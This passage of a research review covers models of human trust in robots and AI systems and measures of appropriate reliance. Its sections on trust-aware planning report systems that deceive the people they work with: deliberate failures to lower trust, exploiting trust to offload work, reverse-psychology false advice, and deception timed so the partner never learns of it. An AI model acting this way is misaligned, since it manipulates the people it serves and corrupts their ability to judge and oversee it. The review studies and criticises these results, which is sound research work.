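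The labels also describe only part of each model. In the ambivalent group, B is about 24 for below-average performance and 9 for above-average performance, so these people's trust was nearly three times as sensitive to performance when it was below average. In the pessimistic group, B is negative in both cases, which taken literally means that finding survivors faster lowers these people's trust, except when it raises performance from below average to above. Perhaps they were reacting to something other than the search rate. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that participants' trust ratings reflected the quality and tone of the interaction more than success at the task, which would be a problem for any model that predicts trust from performance alone.

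### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict trust from a running tally of a person's good and bad experience. The weight of the good experience is α, and the weight of the bad is β. Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. Predicted trust is α/(α + β), the mean of a Beta distribution.

The model is designed to match three regularities, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also lists. Trust depends on its previous value, failures change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with repeated use. For example, if α = 9, β = 1 and both gains are 1, trust starts at 0.9 and one failure lowers it to 0.82. With ten times the experience (α = 90, β = 10), trust also starts at 0.9, but one failure lowers it only to 0.89.

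In both cases the failure moves trust nine times as far as a success would, although both count equally in the tally. A sharp drop in trust after a reliable machine fails therefore doesn't prove that people give failures too much weight, because someone who weighted every outcome equally would also react more to the rare one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to fit the gains, not just compare how far trust moves.

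In this model, trust approaches r·wˢ/(r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ) if the machine succeeds with a constant probability r. With gains of 0.1 and 0.3, this is the formula for T* above, so trust can also converge on the wrong value here. Unlike switched-linear trust, it eventually stops fluctuating, which is a drawback if the machine changes. After 900 successes and 100 failures with equal gains, 20 failures in a row would lower trust only from 0.90 to 0.88. Wen and Mounir (2025) add forgetting to the model in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, but they demonstrate it on simulated drivers.

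Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 people who worked with drones whose threat detection was 70% to 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and it used the other 38 people's data as a starting point. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The weaker of these was somewhat disadvantaged because it normally also uses the person's interventions. When Guo and Yang's model received only every 25th rating, its error rose to 0.085, so its accuracy depends in large part on continuing to collect ratings.

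Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the exercise with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right on 62% to 70% of trials. The model followed trust well for 91 people, called "Bayesian decision makers". Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung in ways the model did not capture. The Bayesian decision makers had average gains of 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, so they didn't overweight failures. The disbelievers' average gains were 0.43 and 6.48. With a detector that is right 66% of the time, these averages lead to long-run trust of about 0.70 for the Bayesian decision makers and 0.11 for the disbelievers.

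On 18% of trials, the disbelievers followed the detector without checking, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. The disbelievers didn't detect threats significantly better, and they scored lower overall because they did worse at the simultaneous tracking task.

A model with a single trust value, based on one tally for all outcomes, can't represent someone who trusts a detector's all-clears more than its alarms. That distinction mattered a great deal in this experiment. In the 62% condition, the detector raised 44 alarms, of which 8 were real, and gave 56 all-clears, of which 54 were correct. A sensible participant would doubt the alarms and believe the all-clears. That participant's trust would have what Lee and See call specificity.

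### Trust repair by a delivery robot

In an input-output hidden Markov model, trust is a hidden state with a few levels, such as low and high. Inputs, such as a failure or an apology, determine the probabilities of moving between levels, and the current level determines the probabilities of the person's choices. The usual fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden levels from the choices and estimating the probabilities from those levels, so it needs no questionnaire. The model can represent the effects of messages, which the tally above ignores, but with two levels it can't represent trust that builds gradually.

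In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues used this model to study how robots might repair trust. They recruited 19 people online and excluded three who did not seem to take the task seriously. The remaining 16 each completed 60 trials as a hospital worker who could let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded by itself 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial of responsibility.

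When trust was high, participants sent the robot on every simple delivery and on 91% of complex ones. When trust was low, the figures were 51% and 46%. The model estimated these probabilities of change between one trial and the next:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
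| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steers the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial preserved high trust best, and the long explanation was the most likely to restore it. These differences are uncertain because they rest on few failures. The 16 participants had 60 trials each and would have seen at most about 240 failures, even if they had always sent the robot. That is roughly 60 per message if the messages were equally common. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

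The experiment's scoring calls into question whether this trust should have been repaired. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. Sending a robot that succeeds 75% of the time earns 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. The points don't account for the effort of steering, but participants were instructed to maximize their score. By that standard, the high-trust participants relied on the robot too much, and a message that restored their trust made them likely to score lower. Some of the messages also included a promise that the failure wouldn't happen again, although the success rate stayed at 75%.

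### Whether behavior can reveal trust

A hidden state inferred from choices may not be trust, so Mangalindan and colleagues compared their estimates with participants' own trust ratings from 1 to 10. They averaged over groups of three trials and dropped one person who always gave the same answer. The median estimate rose with the rating. *When To Seek Help* (2024) found a similar rise in people's reported reliance, with more scatter when trust was low. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with higher reported trust accepted more AI assistance (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95), over-relied more and under-relied less. These correlations are between averages for each trust level, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is for single decisions.

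So behavior gives some information about trust, but it can't determine the absolute level. Suppose a driver's trust is 0.6 and she switches the automation on when her trust exceeds 0.7. A second model halves every quantity, so her trust is 0.3, her threshold is 0.35, and b and c are half as large. Both models predict the same behavior. But if the automation is right half the time, she over-trusts it according to the first model and under-trusts it according to the second. Either model can be used to predict when she will take over, but takeovers alone can't show whether her trust is calibrated.

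Ratings don't fully solve the problem, because a person who marks 60 on a trust scale doesn't necessarily expect the machine to succeed 60% of the time. The disbelievers' long-run trust of 0.11 has the same ambiguity. It would be safer to ask people how often they expect the machine to be right, as the drone experiment did in a separate question. When a program combines ratings with behavior, its trust estimate also depends on how it weights them. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot, acceptance of the system's output counts for about 85% of the estimate and the user's ratings for 15%. A user who accepts advice she distrusts, perhaps for lack of time, could therefore appear to trust it.

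States other than trust can produce the same behavior. In Jeevanandam and Jain's fitted model, six of the 16 drivers crossed only a trust threshold, and three crossed only a risk threshold. A driver who crossed only the risk threshold and switches off the automation at a construction zone may trust it as much as before. A program that detected only the takeover and did not model risk would record a loss of trust.

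People who never change their behavior reveal even less about their trust. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) had to leave out three of 20 drivers because they never switched the automation on or off during the part of the drive used for fitting. A programmer who approves every command poses the same problem, since her trust could be anywhere above her threshold for approval.

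Their method at least makes the uncertainty explicit by computing a range of possible states instead of a single estimate. It rules out states that don't fit the driver's behavior and occasional ratings. The range must contain the true state if random influences stay within fixed bounds and the first part of the drive includes everything the driver might do. Jeevanandam and Jain call the second condition unrealistic. In the test, the range agreed with at least 75% of later ratings for 11 of the 14 drivers in the published results. It covered less than 1% of the possible states for one driver but 38% for another, and ratings can easily agree with a range that wide.

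### From one task to another

The broad types seem to recur. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators in a task where each decision affected the next. Assigning a new person to a type is harder. Chung and Yang predicted people's types from seven personal characteristics with 70% accuracy, but 70% of their participants were Bayesian decision makers, so always guessing that type would do about as well. Their method did have some success identifying the two rarer types.

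Types can recur even if each person's fitted parameters change, and none of these studies fits a person's parameters in one task and tests them in another. The evidence from within a single task isn't encouraging. Jeevanandam and Jain's earlier study refitted the model to the first half of the drive for the seven drivers whose whole drive it had described well, then used it to predict the second half. The error in the predicted ratings stayed within the original limit for only one driver. The model's predictions of when the automation was on were still over 80% accurate for four of the seven, but for another driver the accuracy fell from 84% to 36%.

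Williams and colleagues saw a milder version of this between their two sessions. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group's model had a smaller worst-case error in the second session than the models fitted to individuals, which had apparently overfit the first session. A designer with little data on a new user may therefore do better with a group's parameters than with the user's own, if the designer can tell which group the user belongs to.

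## Choosing actions when trust responds to them

A robot with a model of its user's trust can take into account how its actions will affect that trust. For example, it might do an easy job first so that the user is more willing to let it attempt a hard one later. The robot then influences trust as well as predicting it, and the best plan isn't always the one that raises trust.

### Planning with hidden trust

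In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) worked out how a robot arm should choose actions when a person's trust responds to them. The robot clears a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team's score depends on the object and the outcome.

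| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model, which they call a trust-POMDP, treats trust as a hidden state with seven levels. One part of it is a linear trust update with separate coefficients for each object and outcome. The other part predicts whether the person will step in. Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object. The probability that the person lets the robot continue is then

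S(b·r_s + (1 − b)·r_f)

where r_s and r_f are the scores for success and failure, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

If b is 0.6 for the glass, the expected score from letting the robot continue is −1.8, and the person lets it continue 14% of the time. If b is 0.9, the expected score is +1.8, and she lets it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same increase in b raises the probability only from 65% to 71%, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty. Bottles are therefore a low-risk way to build trust. Even a doubtful person will probably let the robot take one, and each success makes her more likely to let it take the glass.

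The robot has to infer trust from what the person does. Suppose trust is either high or low, with equal probability at the start. A person with high trust lets the robot take the can 80% of the time, and a person with low trust does so 30% of the time. If she lets the robot continue, the probability that her trust is high rises from 50% to 73%. If she steps in, it falls to 22%. The robot then applies the trust update to account for the effect of what she has just seen. When choosing its next action, it considers each option's reward, what the option would reveal about her trust, and how it would change that trust.

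Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online participants. It predicted interventions slightly better than a model without trust, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4. But it has at least three more parameters, and Akaike's criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, would roughly cancel the gain. These data alone give little reason to think the trust score helps predict who will intervene.

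The experiments are better evidence. Chen and colleagues compared the planner with a "myopic" robot that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first. The planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people who watched videos of the robot online, those paired with the planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real arm, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Scores were significantly higher with the planner in both experiments.

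The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention lost the team points. Anything that made people step in less would have raised the score, whether or not it helped them judge the robot. Average trust ratings didn't clearly differ between the two robots. The planner's gain seems to have come from timing, because it had the robot reach for the glass only after trust had risen.

### Failing on purpose

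Chen and colleagues also computed the best plan for a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The robot should therefore reach for the glass first, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to stop it.

They then gave the robot the option of failing deliberately, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts it. If she steps in, her trust is already low, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she lets it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that she will probably stop it when it does.

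The smaller reward makes this plan much more attractive. Failing with three bottles loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot take the glass. With the original reward, failing would lose 3 points, and the likelihood would have to fall by about 38 percentage points.

In 10,000 simulated runs, the plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. Maximizing trust therefore doesn't maximize performance, at least in this model. The comparison doesn't include a robot that maximized the score without deliberate failures, so it doesn't show how much those failures contributed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the deliberate failures on people.

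Chen and colleagues describe the result as calibrating trust. That is fair for the glass, because the person steps in when she should. But the model has a single trust value for all objects, so the robot corrects her mistaken belief about glasses by giving her a mistaken belief about bottles, which it can carry perfectly well. Her trust now lacks what Lee and See call specificity, and she may keep carrying bottles herself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the single value is a limitation. They also point out that their robot arm can't speak; if it could warn people about glasses, it would have much less reason to drop bottles.

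### Manipulation and attempts to prevent it

Deliberate failure looks like deception, because the robot acts to give the person a false impression of what it can do. The plan depends on her not suspecting this. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and that trust depends mainly on how capable it seems. They justify this approach on the grounds that the person and the robot share one score, so she benefits too.

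That defense is weaker when the robot has a goal of its own. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, and each wants plates on the table but would rather the other carried them. If the person knows how little the robot minds carrying, the robot brings all four plates and her payoff is 4. A trusting person tries to learn this from the robot's actions and assumes they aren't meant to influence her. The robot brings only one plate in the first round, so she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself in the second. The robot's payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while hers falls from 4 to 2.

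A rational person, who allows for the robot's incentive to mislead her, avoids this if she starts out fairly confident that the robot finds carrying easy. If she starts out very unsure whether it does, even she ends up carrying two plates.

Losey and Sadigh also tested ten people who balanced a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot. Sometimes the robot tipped the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over. People did more of the work as a result, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. They wrongly came to doubt that this robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, rating this 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Losey and Sadigh see a use for such behavior in rehabilitation, where robots often help too much and patients need to make the effort. Patients could agree to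 it in advance, which would remove much of the objection.

Whether a planner manipulates people can depend on how it assumes they behave when they distrust it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person at each one whether to wear protective gear. If the robot assumes that a distrustful person will ignore it and use her own judgment, misleading her has no benefit. If it assumes that she will do the opposite of what it recommends, the best plan at low trust is to give wrong advice. With trust at one third, wrong advice leads her to the right choice two thirds of the time, compared with one third for correct advice. One piece of wrong advice also lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.29 in the simulation, which makes further wrong advice more effective.

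Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot a bonus for correct advice, which shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth. With the bonus, the robot advises honestly at most trust levels early in the mission. It still misleads distrustful people at the last site, where the bonus is almost zero.

The bonus adds little to the average mission loss when trust starts high. With an accurate robot, it raises the loss from 798 to 801 if initial trust is two thirds, and from 768 to 833 if initial trust is one third. These figures assume that distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If they instead use their own judgment while the robot plans for them to do the opposite, the loss at low initial trust is 809 without the bonus and 763 with it. It would be 711 if the robot had the correct model. Guo and colleagues therefore found that the bonus partly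 protects against a wrong model of the person, but that a correct model is better.

Rewarding trust can also produce a robot that deceives people mainly when they won't find out. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated the card game Cheat, with a robot advising its partner whether to challenge an opponent's claim. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the partner is unaware of this. A policy trained only to win used reverse psychology successfully 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. Adding trust to the reward changed these figures to 192 and 1,468.

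The total fell by more than half, but the second figure more than tripled. When the opponent is honest and the trick works, nobody makes a challenge, the cards stay face down and the partner never learns that the advice was wrong. The partner also made the right choice less often at low trust, 42% of the time instead of 73%. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance, but it calibrates trust poorly because the partner misses the evidence that would correct their trust.

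A machine can be less effective when people can predict what it will do. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator alongside a car that needed to merge into their lane. Each person met three versions of the car, 20 times each. The first made it clear that it would give way, and drivers increasingly refused to let it in. The second kept drivers uncertain about what it would do. The third switched to this unpredictable behavior when its recent merges had gone badly or drivers seemed to expect it to yield. It was about as effective at getting people to yield as the car that was always unpredictable. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 3 for the one that switched, and 2 for the one that was always unpredictable.

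In that controller, "trust" means making the car's behavior predictable. The drivers who blocked the predictable car had judged it correctly, so their high trust was reasonable. The unpredictable behavior took away accurate knowledge that drivers were using against the car. That may be justified if the car would otherwise never get to merge, but it makes drivers' trust less well calibrated.

Mun and colleagues cite *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which presents a way to influence people openly. It builds on a standard economic model in which a sender commits to a rule for sending signals, and the receiver knows the rule when she interprets them. It proves that below some level of trust, no such rule can move the receiver from her default action. This is another drawback of deliberate failure, because a robot that has lowered trust too far may be unable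 to persuade its user later, even when its advice is good.

### Setting a target for trust

A designer can also set explicit requirements for trust. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and in what order. In one example, a self-driving car must visit junctions G, J and L in that order, the driver's trust must never fall below 2 out of 7, and the probability that trust is 6 or higher on arrival at L must be at least 50%.

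The planner works with probabilities over trust levels, as in the table-clearing task, and also records how much of the requirement the trip has met so far. Yu and colleagues prove that the best chance of satisfying the requirement equals the best chance of reaching a state where this record is complete, which reduces the problem to reaching a goal. They also show that a modified standard planning algorithm gives upper and lower bounds on that chance.

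For two such requirements, the computed chances of success were 0.84 and 0.73. In a driving simulator, 18 of 21 drivers (0.86) completed trips that met the first requirement, and 17 (0.81) completed trips that met the second. Routes that accounted for trust succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for routes that ignored it, but there was no significance test. Those percentages match 34 and 31 trips out of 40, so the advantage may amount to three trips, although 21 drivers should have made 42 trips of each kind.

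The trust targets in this study don't depend on how well the car drives. The planner chooses only the route, so it could meet the target by avoiding streets where an incident might lower trust. The driver would then arrive with high trust partly because she hadn't seen the car's weaknesses. The logic allows better requirements. For example, if the car handled oncoming trucks badly, a designer could require low trust before any street where it might meet one. Yu and colleagues didn't test such a requirement, and the designer would need to know the car's reliability to write it.

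### A proof that trust settles

The planners above depend on a detailed model of the person. Control theorists often look instead for guarantees that cover a whole class of models. Williams, Chapman and Manzie (2024) prove such a guarantee for a commander who supervises a team of robots in *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction*.

The framework has five parts, linked in a loop. A status interface reports what the robots are doing. The commander uses the reports to estimate performance. That estimate changes her trust, which determines her commands. A second interface passes the commands to the robots, and the robots and their controller carry them out. The framework is "event-triggered" because each interface sends an update only when the last one has become sufficiently inaccurate and a minimum time has passed. This lets the commander attend to other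 work between updates.

Feedback can make such a loop unstable. A drop in performance lowers trust, and the commander's response may lower performance further. The theorem rules this out with a small-gain condition, which requires any disturbance to come back smaller after a trip around the loop. To state it, Williams and colleagues split the loop into the robots' side and the commander's side and measure how far each is from rest. Two functions, χ_p and χ_c, limit how strongly each side can disturb the other. The condition is

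χ_p(χ_c(s)) < s for every s > 0

Suppose the two functions multiply by 0.8 and 1.2. A disturbance of size 1 returns as 0.96, then 0.92, and shrinks toward zero. If they multiply by 0.8 and 1.3 instead, it returns as 1.04, and the theorem no longer applies. The system might still be stable, because the functions describe the worst case.

If this condition and some technical assumptions hold, and the minimum times between updates are short enough, the loop is "uniformly globally asymptotically stable", which means that performance, trust and the robots' behavior converge to their resting values wherever the loop starts. Williams and colleagues call the conditions conservative and say that the required functions are hard to find for all but the simplest systems. A designer may therefore be unable to prove that a stable system is stable.

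A simulated search for survivors illustrates the theorem. The commander's trust, T, follows the equation dT/dt = 0.5(P − T), where P is her estimate of performance, and she spreads the robots farther apart as her trust rises. Trust started at 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99 in different runs and converged to the same level when the minimum time between updates was 0.1 or 1 second, but not when it was 20 seconds.

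As in the switched-linear model, trust can be stable but wrong here, because the theorem doesn't connect its resting level to the machine's true reliability. With the equation above, a commander who estimates performance accurately ends up with accurate trust. If another commander is biased in the machine's favor, so that her trust follows dT/dt = 0.5(P + 0.3 − T), her trust settles 0.3 higher. If x is the distance between trust and its resting level, both commanders have the same equation, dx/dt = −0.5x. A stability proof deals only with x, so it applies equally to the accurate commander and to the one who will always trust the robots too much.

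The general trust equation takes as inputs the commander's estimate of performance, her personal characteristics, her surroundings and her current trust. The robots' actual reliability isn't an input, so it can affect trust only through the reports she receives. The designer controls those reports and could use them to correct a known bias. But an interface that reported 90% success for robots that succeed 60% of the time could also produce stable trust.

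Even honest reports can measure the wrong thing. In the simulated search, performance is mostly the share of survivors found so far, so robots that detect people on the first pass would end up with much the same trust as robots that need five passes, provided both eventually found everyone.

### Recommendations that people may ignore

A planner needs to know the rewards in advance, but in a multi-armed bandit problem, a system has to learn which of K options has the highest average reward by trying them. Its regret measures the reward lost while learning. *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits* (Cai and Zhang, 2024) adds a person who chooses an option in each round after the system recommends one. She follows the recommendation with probability t, which is her trust, and otherwise makes her own choice. The system sees which option she took and the reward it gave, but not her trust.

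Her trust after n recommendations is

t = (1 + s)/(2 + n)

where s is the number of recommendations that came from her "trusted set", the options whose recommendation makes her trust the system more. This resembles the tally of successes and failures in Guo and Yang's model, but it doesn't count successes. Recommending an option she already favors raises her trust even if it pays nothing, and recommending any other option lowers her trust however well it pays. Cai and Zhang describe the set as her prior beliefs or preferences, so "trust" here is close to a record of how often the system has agreed with her.

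Suppose there are ten options and she trusts one. If the system starts by recommending each option ten times, then s = 10 and n = 100, and her trust is 11/102, or about 0.11. After another 100 recommendations, all of the trusted option, it is 111/202, or about 0.55. Reaching 0.9 would take 808 consecutive recommendations of the trusted option after the first 100, so a short period of exploring all the options equally can keep trust low for a long time.

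The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for bandit problems, works poorly when a person can ignore its recommendations. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and recommends the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for rarely tried options, so that the algorithm explores them. But when the person ignores a recommendation, that option remains untried and keeps its large bonus. UCB keeps recommending it, and the person's trust falls further.

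Cai and Zhang prove that UCB's expected regret over H rounds can be at least cH/√log H, where c is a constant. Because √log H grows so slowly, the loss per round barely falls as H increases. Their proof uses a case with 260 options, where the best option gives twice the reward of any other and is the only one the person trusts. On her own, she picks the best option half the time and the same inferior option the other half, so she gets three quarters of the best possible reward. UCB's early recommendations destroy her trust, and she continues to get about three quarters of the best possible reward from then on. For a million rounds, the proof's bounds put her average trust below 4%.

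Her early distrust is justified. All but one of the 260 options give her less reward than choosing for herself, so most of the recommendations are bad for her. But her distrust lasts long after the system could have learned which option is best.

Cai and Zhang's two-stage method first recommends each option many times in a row and checks whether the person becomes more or less willing to follow, which reveals her trusted set. It then runs UCB on the trusted options only, so every recommendation raises her trust. Up to constants, the regret is at most √(KH log H) + K⁴ log² H. They prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KH), even when people follow every recommendation, so in the long run distrust adds almost nothing to the regret that learning makes unavoidable.

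The long-run guarantee may become meaningful only after a very large number of rounds. The first stage lasts 60K⁴ log H rounds. With ten options and ten million rounds in total, it takes up about 9.7 million of them, including some 967,000 consecutive recommendations of each option. The second term of the bound becomes negligible only when H is around K⁷ log³ H, which for ten options is more than 100 billion rounds. These figures come from constants chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer rounds. Cai and Zhang say it is unclear whether the K⁴ factor is unavoidable. Their method beat UCB in a simulation with ten options, but they haven't tested it with people.

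The guarantee also assumes that the trusted set contains a best option. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.9 and option B gives 0.6, but the person trusts only B. In the second stage, the system recommends B every time. As her trust climbs toward 1, she gets about 0.3 less per round than A would give, or about 300,000 less over a million rounds. If she would have picked A half the time on her own, she would have averaged 0.75, so she does worse as she trusts the system more.

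This could happen in one of Cai and Zhang's examples, where people in an emergency prefer the shortest way out, although congestion may make another route better. If they trust only the shortest route, the assumption fails when they most need advice.

When the assumption holds, over-reliance almost disappears from the model. The expected loss in a round is

t·(r* − r_rec) + (1 − t)·(r* − r_own)

where r* is the best option's average payoff, r_rec is the recommended option's, and r_own is what the person earns on average by choosing for herself. Once the system recommends the best option, the first part is zero and the second shrinks as t rises. From then on, more trust can never hurt, and full trust is ideal. Trust can be costly earlier, while the system is still exploring. If it recommends an option that pays 0.2 to someone who would earn 0.75 on her own, following it costs her 0.55. But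 this is a temporary price of learning.

Full trust can be ideal in the model because the best option is the same in every round. A person who has found that option never needs to judge whether the system is right. A programmer reviewing a coding agent's commands has to judge each one, because following the agent may be best for one command and disastrous for the next.

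## How much reliance is the right amount

A programmer who reviews an AI agent's commands one at a time can approve the right number and still approve the wrong ones. To judge whether she relied on the agent correctly, researchers need a standard for what she should have done with each command.

### Judging by the outcome

Researchers usually judge reliance by how each case turned out. Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance this way and 8 measured under-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, sets the ideal rate of both errors at 0%. A team counts as under-relying if it keeps a wrong answer when the right one appeared anywhere in either system's output, even in an explanation.

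Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that this standard relies on hindsight. They describe two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the standard counts following the AI as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no loan officer could have told the applications apart. They would rather judge the person's strategy, which is sound if she follows the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would.

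A person's best strategy depends on what she knows about the AI. If she knows only that it is right more often than she is, she should always follow it, and the pair will be no more accurate than the AI alone. If she also knows that most of its errors are false alarms, as in Chung and Yang's threat-detection experiment, she can accept its all-clears and check its alarms.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person who would get 70 right alone follows the AI in 95 cases and wrongly overrides it in the other 5, so she gets 85 right. She would have got 90 right by always following it, so she should have relied on it more. But by the usual definition her main problem is over-reliance, because 10 of her 15 errors came from accepting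 wrong recommendations. A designer who responded by making her more skeptical could easily lower her score.

### A rational person as the standard

Guo and colleagues separate two jobs that one person usually does: forming her own recommendation, and deciding whether to follow it or the AI's. Her reliance level is

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

where a is her final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is her own. Only disagreements count, because when the two recommendations match, her decision doesn't show which one she followed.

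The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which a rational decision-maker facing the same choice would follow the AI. She sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A real person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than she would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) favors this kind of definition because it allows for the limited information people have when they decide.

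Guo and colleagues then define the rational baseline as the payoff from always following whichever source is better on average, and the rational benchmark as the rational decision-maker's payoff from choosing case by case. The difference, Δ, is the most anyone can gain by choosing well between the two recommendations.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, each with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases and 40% of the 40 unusual ones. Each correct decision earns one point.

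| Policy | Reliance level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0% | 30 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 70 |
| Follow it in the routine cases only | 60% | 78 |
| Follow it in a random 60% of cases | 60% | 54 |

Always following the AI earns 54 points in the routine cases and 16 in the unusual ones, so the baseline is 70. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the routine cases, which earns the same 54 points, and uses her own judgment in the unusual ones, which earns 24. The benchmark is therefore 78, Δ is 8, and the appropriate reliance level is 60%. Someone who follows the AI in a random 60% of cases also has the appropriate reliance level, but she earns 16 points fewer than the AI alone.

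Even the rational decision-maker accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Under the usual definition, all 22 would be instances of inappropriate reliance, although she made no avoidable mistake.

Outcome-based measures can still be informative when combined. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the example, the rational decision-maker scores 77% and 80%, while the random follower scores 60% and 40%.

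Riedl and Weidmann (2026) note in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that two such scores add up to 100% for anyone who chooses without regard to who is right. They found a sum of 147% among people who answered multiple-choice questions and then discussed them with a chatbot, which is good evidence that these people could often tell right answers from wrong ones. The sum doesn't show how much better they could have done with the information they had.

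Access to an AI cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives this result formally and concludes that when a person and an AI together fail to beat either alone, the cause must be how the person uses the AI. Because the result assumes an ideal user, it does not guarantee that real people will do at least as well with an AI as without one.

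### Following too often or in the wrong cases

People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these errors, Guo and colleagues calculate Rᵐ, the best payoff anyone could earn at the person's actual reliance level. If R is the benchmark and B is what the person actually earns, then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

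Suppose someone in the example follows the AI 80 times and earns 68 points. The best way to follow it 80 times is in all 60 routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones, which earns 74. Her reliance loss is 4/8, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is 6/8, or 0.75. The total is above 1, so she did worse than the better source alone. The random follower has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 3.

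Measuring the loss in points keeps harmless differences in reliance from looking serious. If the AI were right in 49% of the unusual cases instead of 40%, the appropriate level would still be 60%, but someone who followed the AI every time would lose less than one point.

The split can also mislead, because it can seem to imply that a person should follow the AI less when always following it is her best policy. A person who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, since she never has to choose which recommendations to follow. Reliance loss is what she would regain by changing her reliance level and also choosing the cases perfectly. If she can't tell routine cases from unusual ones, she would lose 16 points by cutting her reliance to the "appropriate" 60%, so she does best by always following the AI.

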